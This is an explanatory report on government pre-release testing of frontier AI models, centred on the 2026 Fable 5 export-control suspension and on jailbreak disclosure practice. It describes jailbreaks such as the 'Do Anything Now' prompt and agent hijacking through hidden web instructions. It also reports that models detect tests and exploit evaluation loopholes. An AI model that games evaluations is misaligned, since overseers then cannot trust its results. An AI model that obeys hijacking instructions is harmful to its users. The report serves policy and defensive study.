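# Pre-release government review of frontier AI models: intake, deadlines, safe harbour and accountability

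## What review before release means

In a pre-release review, a government body examines an AI model before its developer offers it widely. The reviewers try to find out what the model could help a malicious or careless user do, and how well its protections would hold. This review is not a licence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, writes that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. In the United States, developers of models with strong hacking abilities may give the government early access under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing or preclearance regime.

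Formally, a developer can still release a model after a reviewer reports problems with it, but governments have other powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control directive to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recounts the episode in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

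### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, in which "general-purpose" means able to perform a variety of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a frontier model in the spring of 2026. A program that only predicts protein shapes is not general-purpose, so it does not qualify however good it is. Because the definition is relative, a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear.

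A capability evaluation systematically tests what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. For example, testers hide a secret on a test machine and count how often the model breaks in and retrieves it. The AI Security Institute also runs studies in which novices or computer science undergraduates attempt potentially harmful tasks with an AI's help, and researchers measure whether that help improves their performance. These studies come closer to measuring what a government cares about, since a model can score well on an exam and still be of little use to a beginner.

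Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as the training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Testing safeguards is separate from testing capability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. For this reason, developers frequently give the US government's testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. The testers then measure roughly what an attacker would get after defeating every protection.

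One common safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks requests and answers that look harmful. A classifier might cut off an answer as it turns into instructions for making a nerve agent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses classifiers in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange between user and model, and only the suspicious ones go on to a larger and more accurate classifier. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

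A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, as when a chemistry student's exam question sets off a weapons filter. A low average rate can hide many of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in tests, Anthropic's earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard set of chemistry exam questions but 26% of those from a much harder, graduate-level set. Tight filters most affect specialists, who also have the most legitimate use for the answers. Asking a developer to tighten its safeguards means asking for more false positives, which Anthropic knowingly accepted with Fable 5 when it "deliberately" tuned the safeguards to be cautious.

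A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. For example, Cunningham and colleagues print a riddle that leads a model to describe, in veiled language, how to make hydrochloric acid, and the riddle as written works only for that chemical. A universal jailbreak unlocks many behaviours. CNAS gives the example of the "Do Anything Now" text that users shared after ChatGPT launched. A user could add it to almost any forbidden question, such as one about hacking or weapons, and the model would answer.

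The line between narrow and universal jailbreaks depends on whose definition is used. Anthropic's researchers reserve "universal" for an attack that works consistently on a majority of the target questions in a given domain, while CNAS asks only that the same added text work across many different requests. An attack that got a model to answer forty of a hundred forbidden questions about chemical weapons would be universal under CNAS's definition but not under Anthropic's. The difference matters because Anthropic publicly defended Fable 5 by saying that the reported flaw was a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

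No developer has unbeatable safeguards. Anthropic's paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and none found an attack that drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Three months later, in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results concern different models and different attackers, so they do not show which company has stronger safeguards. They do suggest that it is more useful for reviewers to ask how much time, skill and money a jailbreak takes than whether one exists, since one nearly always does.

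### Why release is the moment that counts

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. If a flaw is found, the developer can retune a classifier, close an account or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. Late discovery does harm, because the developer can't take back answers the model has already given and customers lose a service they had built on, but the developer can still act.

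An open-weight model leaves no such option, because once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy, run and retrain the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. Its priorities include pre-release tests for worst-case misuse, including tests that deliberately retrain the model for harm. A review has to produce its findings before publication to change what the developer releases, since later findings can only help other people prepare.

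The two kinds of release are also linked. The AI Security Institute compared leading models on hacking tasks and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a dangerous hacking ability that reviewers find in a hosted model in January may by summer be in an open-weight model that anyone can copy. Holding back the hosted model still gives defenders those months to repair their systems, but it doesn't permanently prevent others from getting the ability.

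Developers use new models inside their own companies before releasing them, so a review that begins when a developer decides to launch will miss that period. The Singapore document proposes secure infrastructure for informing outside authorities of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. NIST says that CAISI, the US testing centre, has already evaluated some state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased.

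### Submissions and outside reports

A reviewing body receives models from developers before launch and reports of flaws from outsiders at any time. Most of these reports are about models already in use.

A developer who submits a model chooses the date, supplies technical help and deals with the testers under a signed agreement. The testers search for dangers nobody has yet identified. A report from outside, by contrast, begins with an alleged flaw. It may come from a rival company's security team or a student, and the evidence may be a complete transcript or a phone call. Someone then has to establish whether the flaw is real, how far it extends and which other models share it, possibly while other people are finding the same flaw. In the Fable 5 case, researchers at Amazon and several other companies sent reports within days of launch, and Anthropic complained that the government had offered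 only "verbal evidence".

Software companies have long handled reports of flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. AI models mostly lack an equivalent. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to receive each new jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and authorise disclosure. NIST's announcements of its testing agreements concern the models of the companies that signed and mention no channel for outsiders.

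A government could give the two streams to different offices, but it would need to link their records, because a jailbreak that an outsider reports in a public model may work just as well on its unreleased successor, which testers could be examining that same week.

### The reviewing bodies and the record to May 2026

Four bodies recur in what follows.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST and is the AI industry's main point of contact for testing within the US government. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
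- UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its findings go back to the developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and it has a leading part in the classified testing that the 2026 executive order set up.
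- The Office of the National Cyber Director is the White House's cyber policy office. In May 2026 it was drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and, since the autumn of 2026, has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change followed an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. This report uses the name CAISI for all dates after June 2025.

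The American arrangements grew out of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 on the safe and transparent development of their models. An executive order that year led to the founding of the AI Safety Institute, which announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that gave the institute a framework for access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

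President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the testing continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and the department directed the new centre towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps that wording.

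On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had already renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios traced the administration's change of position to a new class of models that find security flaws extraordinarily fast, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public.

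NIST said it had completed "more than 40" evaluations by that date. The figure shows an established practice, but it counts evaluations rather than models, and NIST did not say how many took place before release and how many after. It also did not disclose how many found something serious, or whether any developer delayed or changed a launch as a result.

### Four tests of an effective review

A review should be judged on whether it finds serious dangers, gives answers in time to matter, treats similar cases alike, and can be checked by outsiders. The number of evaluations measures only how much reviewing was done.

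Review is meant to find dangers, but this is the hardest part to verify, because a weak test can produce the same clean result as a safe model. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before deployment has become less reliable, since models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. Testing has still changed what companies do. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Outside reports offer a partial check on the reviewers. If an outsider finds a grave flaw in a model the government has already examined, someone should have to explain why the reviewers missed it.

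The deadline for a review depends on what is being reviewed. Review of a submitted model has to finish before launch, especially if the weights will be open, because they can't be recalled once released. Review of a reported jailbreak has to finish before the method spreads. The time needed for testing also varies widely. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but a study with human participants takes far longer to recruit for and run. The 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days of early access. An earlier draft, which the president declined to sign, gave it 90.

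Like treatment means that models with similar abilities and weaknesses meet the same response, whoever made them. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI jailbroke both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 within hours, yet Fable 5 became the first AI model that the US government restricted through export controls. The cases may well have differed, as the Fable 5 directive followed separate reports from industry, and what an attacker could do with each jailbreak matters more than how quickly testers found it. But without a common scale of severity, nobody outside the government could tell whether the difference in treatment was fair, and officials probably could not either.

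Outside checking is routine in other fields. US road safety officials, for example, crash-test cars, analyse the results and share the data with the public. AI testers have reason to withhold some of their results, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous, and UK AISI does so on these grounds. A government can keep such findings secret and still publish its rules for testing, but in the United States the rules are also hard to see. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when the administration settled its voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, a White House official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the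 classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

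## The Fable 5 suspension: intervention without a procedure

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline, about a day after officials heard of a flaw. Executive Order 14409 was then ten days old, and agencies had not yet built the voluntary tests it called for. Officials lifted the restriction 18 days later. They and Anthropic have given conflicting accounts of what the flaw allowed and whether the company refused to fix it.

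### Before the launch

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme began with 12 partners, and Anthropic added about 40 US companies in consultation with security agencies. It later submitted a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the government approved it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

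Relations were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger ones, went to the public. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up.

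Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead anyway. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order. These accounts are compatible, since officials can approve a launch and still expect quick action on any flaw found afterward.

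### From Amazon's finding to the directive

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

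The finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies, were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

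According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that an attacker could strip the safeguards away. Any such check was quick. A source at Anthropic told Axios that by 1 p.m. on Friday the government was on the phone, giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down and citing a "national security threat" without further details.

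Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke with officials several times that day. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names Bessent, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross among the participants, with the Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler joining for part of the discussions. Amodei argued that the bypass was limited and specific. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

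### What the directive ordered

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect at once, without public rulemaking. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The restriction inside the country relies on the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

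Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to come down, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that the law extended this far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it best suited to a model's weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet applied it to all foreign nationals and identified no such use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June.

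Using an export rule also affected the outcome. Such a rule controls who may receive something, so it gave officials no direct way to order the repair they said they wanted.

### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the most detailed official account in a social media post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Other officials spoke anonymously to reporters. Anthropic's account comes from its 12 June statement and from people close to the company.

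| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A credible partner of both sides reported the jailbreak, and the NSA checked it | The government gave only "verbal evidence", then a letter without specifics |
| What the bypass allowed | Operation of a cyber weapon | Discovery of a few minor, known flaws that other public models also find |
| What the government asked | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
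| How Anthropic answered | Amodei refused, after hours of officials "begging" | The company never refused to fix anything |

The two sides' accounts of the alleged refusal are closer than they sound. Both describe Amodei defending the safeguards on 12 June, and Anthropic kept the models online until the letter came. An official who had asked for a takedown would regard that as a refusal, but Anthropic could still truthfully deny refusing a repair if, as it says, nobody had given it details of what to repair.

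The phrase "verbal evidence" also needs careful reading, because by that evening Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. It knew roughly what Amazon had found, but it did not have the government's own findings or confirmation that the directive was based on this report.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in the talks about Fable 5. The suspicion would explain a ban on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since American criminals can use a jailbreak too. However, Lutnick's remark to Amodei suggests that the ban was mainly a way to get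 the models offline. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Because Lutnick's letter did not set out the concern, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these motives mattered.

### What the bypass actually showed

Anthropic later ran Amazon's tasks on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic conceded that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard, but said the technique only got Fable 5 to answer probably harmless requests, which it had been tuned to block as a safety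 margin, and did not unlock any dangerous abilities.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, went further. Anthropic had privately sent Moussouris the Amazon report and asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris describes the results as the everyday work of people who protect software: finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. On this reading, Amazon had not bypassed a guardrail, and Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

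Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to read the report, appeared to be the only outside expert who had done so, which makes this assessment valuable but hard to check. An official dismissed Moussouris to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on the technical question.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was ordinary, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers worked with code whose flaws were already public or which they had planted themselves. A weak model may do as well as a strong one on such code. Officials feared what Fable 5 might do with a difficult flaw that nobody had yet found. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the bypass as Moussouris describes it did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, linking several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human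 help. Fox Business reported the opposite claim from administration officials, that the workaround opened the model's full hacking abilities, but the officials did not publish evidence for it.

Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross and published on 14 June. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed within two days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their central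 argument, that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with others already in daily use.

Moussouris acknowledged that these colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore useful evidence of how defenders use such models and what rival products can do, but very weak evidence about the finding itself.

An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials and critics disagreed mainly because officials were judging the underlying model's capabilities, while critics were judging what users had obtained from it despite the safeguards. Both matter to a sound decision, because the danger of a jailbreak depends on how capable the model is and how much of that capability the jailbreak makes available.

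### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic made more, and the heads of various agencies then gradually gave their approval.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for this limited release and reserved the right to change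 the list "at any time".

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June in a letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

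The fix was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that description is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown, although CAISI could have held that view of the old safeguards and still wanted this gap closed. The government did carry out a serious technical review of Fable 5's safeguards in June, but it did most of the review after suspending the model.

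### GPT-5.6 and the testimony in Congress

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI received a request from two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government would approve, but they issued no formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

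Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had been showing them the model since before the Fable 5 directive, but still agreed to a staged release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. On 3 July, GPT-5.6 was still on hold and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government.

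A company that had just seen a rival lose its best product overnight had good reason to treat such a request as binding. Kessler came close to confirming this in July. The executive order describes its pathway as voluntary, but Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that pathway.

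Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, also confirmed that the Fable 5 directive had not gone through interagency review and told the committee that none was required. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, whereas an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm or deny Jassy's involvement. Kessler said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Press accounts of 12 June had credited the NSA with the check, so it is uncertain who did the evaluation.

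Many officials from other agencies had joined the calls that day. A formal review would also have required each department to record its view before the letter went out. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not equate to more national security.

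### The case for acting quickly

Given what officials believed on 12 June, it was reasonable to act quickly. Anthropic had called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with safeguards. TechSpot reported that Mythos had cracked classified NSA systems "not in weeks, but in hours", an account that Senator Mark Warner attributed to General Joshua Rudd, the agency's director. An official who believed this, and who had just heard that attackers could remove the safeguards, would have thought that hundreds of millions of people could gain access to a tool that powerful. Six companies had called about the gap in the safeguards, so others could presumably find it too. Officials could also lift a pause that proved mistaken, but they could not take back an exploit once a criminal had it.

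This argument justifies a pause before the investigation was complete, but it is a much weaker justification for 18 days of restriction or the absence of written reasons. The pause also took away a tool that defenders were using, and Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Acting quickly did not rule out a proper check. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that 72 hours is enough to validate one specific claim about a model, provided the evaluators already have results from testing it before release.

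### The steps that were missing

On 11 June, no government office was designated to receive the finding. Jassy mentioned it on a call about another subject and was passed to the treasury secretary, while the other companies called various senior officials. An office that logged all the reports in one place could have established by Friday morning whether six companies had found one flaw or six different ones. Anthropic believed that the government had received only one.

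On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic lacked a written report from the government. Amazon had written up its finding, but according to Anthropic, officials raised their concern by telephone and then sent a letter without details. A single page naming the technique, the evidence and the remedy officials wanted would have let Anthropic's engineers start on the right problem and prevented the later dispute over whether officials had asked for a repair or a withdrawal.

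The reported NSA check seems to have addressed whether the safeguards failed. Before the letter went out, someone also needed to test whether other public models could reproduce the results, to learn whether Fable 5 added anything to what attackers already had. Anthropic asserted on 12 June that it did not, but published its fuller comparison only on 30 June. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

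Even with shared test results, the two sides had no agreed severity scale that would have settled their disagreement. Sacks saw a cyber weapon, while Amodei saw a minor flaw. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to answer, which is long enough to switch a model off but not to reproduce a finding, contest it or train a new classifier. The government had no published deadline. Once Anthropic had proposed a fix, it could not know whether a decision would take a day or a month. The House members also asked Lutnick for a timeline.

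Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic could not appeal to anyone independent of the original decision. Lutnick imposed the restriction, loosened it, lifted it and, in the letter of 26 June, kept the right to adjust it again. The House members had to ask who in the administration could restore access and by what criteria. A court challenge was one alternative, and Legion LegalTech filed one, but the controls were lifted a week later. OpenAI was in a weaker position still, because it had agreed to a White House request and so had no order to challenge.

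## Where the comparison with software flaws holds and fails

For decades, software security has had most of the steps that were missing from the Fable 5 case. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a web browser usually knows where to report it, what the company should do next and roughly when the details will become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that AI developers should adopt a similar system for jailbreaks. Much of the system does transfer, but software companies developed it for mistakes that a programmer can find and remove, which most jailbreaks are not.

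### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed web request lets a stranger run commands on any server that uses a certain program. Under coordinated disclosure, the case would normally go through these steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, or to a coordinator if the company does not respond or several companies share the flaw.
2. The company acknowledges the report.
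3. Its engineers reproduce the flaw on their own machines to confirm that it is real.
4. They score its severity, often on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, and rank it against their other work.
5. They write and test a patch, or a workaround if they can't yet produce a patch.
6. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date. In practice this embargo begins with the report.
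7. The company and the researcher publish an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everybody refer to the same flaw.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes much the same sequence and adds deployment, in which the people who run the software install the patch. Until they do, attackers can also use the advisory to find the flaw.

The practice owes much to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC has worked on disclosure since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October of that year it would publish reported vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. The limit still stands. CERT/CC explains in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that large organisations already find 45 days hard to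 meet, so a shorter limit would not help, and that without a limit, researchers often feel they have to publish on their own to force a company to act.

Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows twice as long, and its *90+30 policy* has firmer rules for exceptions.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 45 days from the report | 90 days from the report |
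| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner, case by case | 7 days |
| The company needs longer | Later, if the fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | Up to 14 more days, if a patch is nearly ready |

If the company patches the flaw in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publicly names the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting the flaw to the company, without describing the flaw.

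These limits give the company time to write a patch and give the researcher a date after which the company can no longer keep the finding secret. This compromise makes sense if a patch ends the problem and few other people find the flaw in the meantime.

### Ordinary bugs in AI products

An AI product consists of a model and a lot of conventional software around it, such as login systems, browsers and file stores. Flaws in that software are like flaws in any other software. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from July 2025, when CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. CAISI had studied the system before launch and then tested the released version.

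CAISI's team found two security vulnerabilities, which it first thought attackers could not exploit because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an AI agent mistakes instructions hidden in a web page or other text for its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

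OpenAI could move that fast partly because it ran the product on its own servers and had no patch to distribute. It also chose to publicise this case, so a day may not be typical. But SecurityWeek reports a similar case from June 2026. The security firm Zenity showed how an attacker could email instructions to an invisible AI agent, which would carry them out and email back the results. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw four days after Zenity disclosed it.

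Legitimate users don't need to take over someone else's browser session, so OpenAI could fix these flaws without removing anything useful. Companies are used to reports of this kind. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The policies covered flaws defined by ordinary security goals, such as keeping data private, 91% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% of the time. More than a third of the vendors had no channel for reports of any kind.

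Piao and colleagues describe a view that AI flaws need no special treatment because only the outcome matters. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This approach works well for hijacked agents but is less helpful for jailbreaks, where a user gets an answer from a model without anyone breaking into a system.

### A jailbreak becomes rarer but seldom disappears

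If a program lacks a password check, a programmer can add one, and the program will then run it every time. A model's refusals instead come from training, which gives the model an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. CNAS explains that better data can sharpen this boundary but never make it perfect, so attackers can keep finding harmful requests that the model will answer. Anthropic likewise considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

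OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 shows what repair means under these conditions. From May to August, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies or retrained classifiers. UK AISI then attacked again. By the end, it could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker's account before the attack succeeded. OpenAI fixed the two vulnerabilities CAISI found in a day, but it spent about three months making these jailbreaks hard to find.

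OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar routine for a browser agent. An automated attacker keeps searching for new ways to hijack the agent, so OpenAI can block them before criminals use them.

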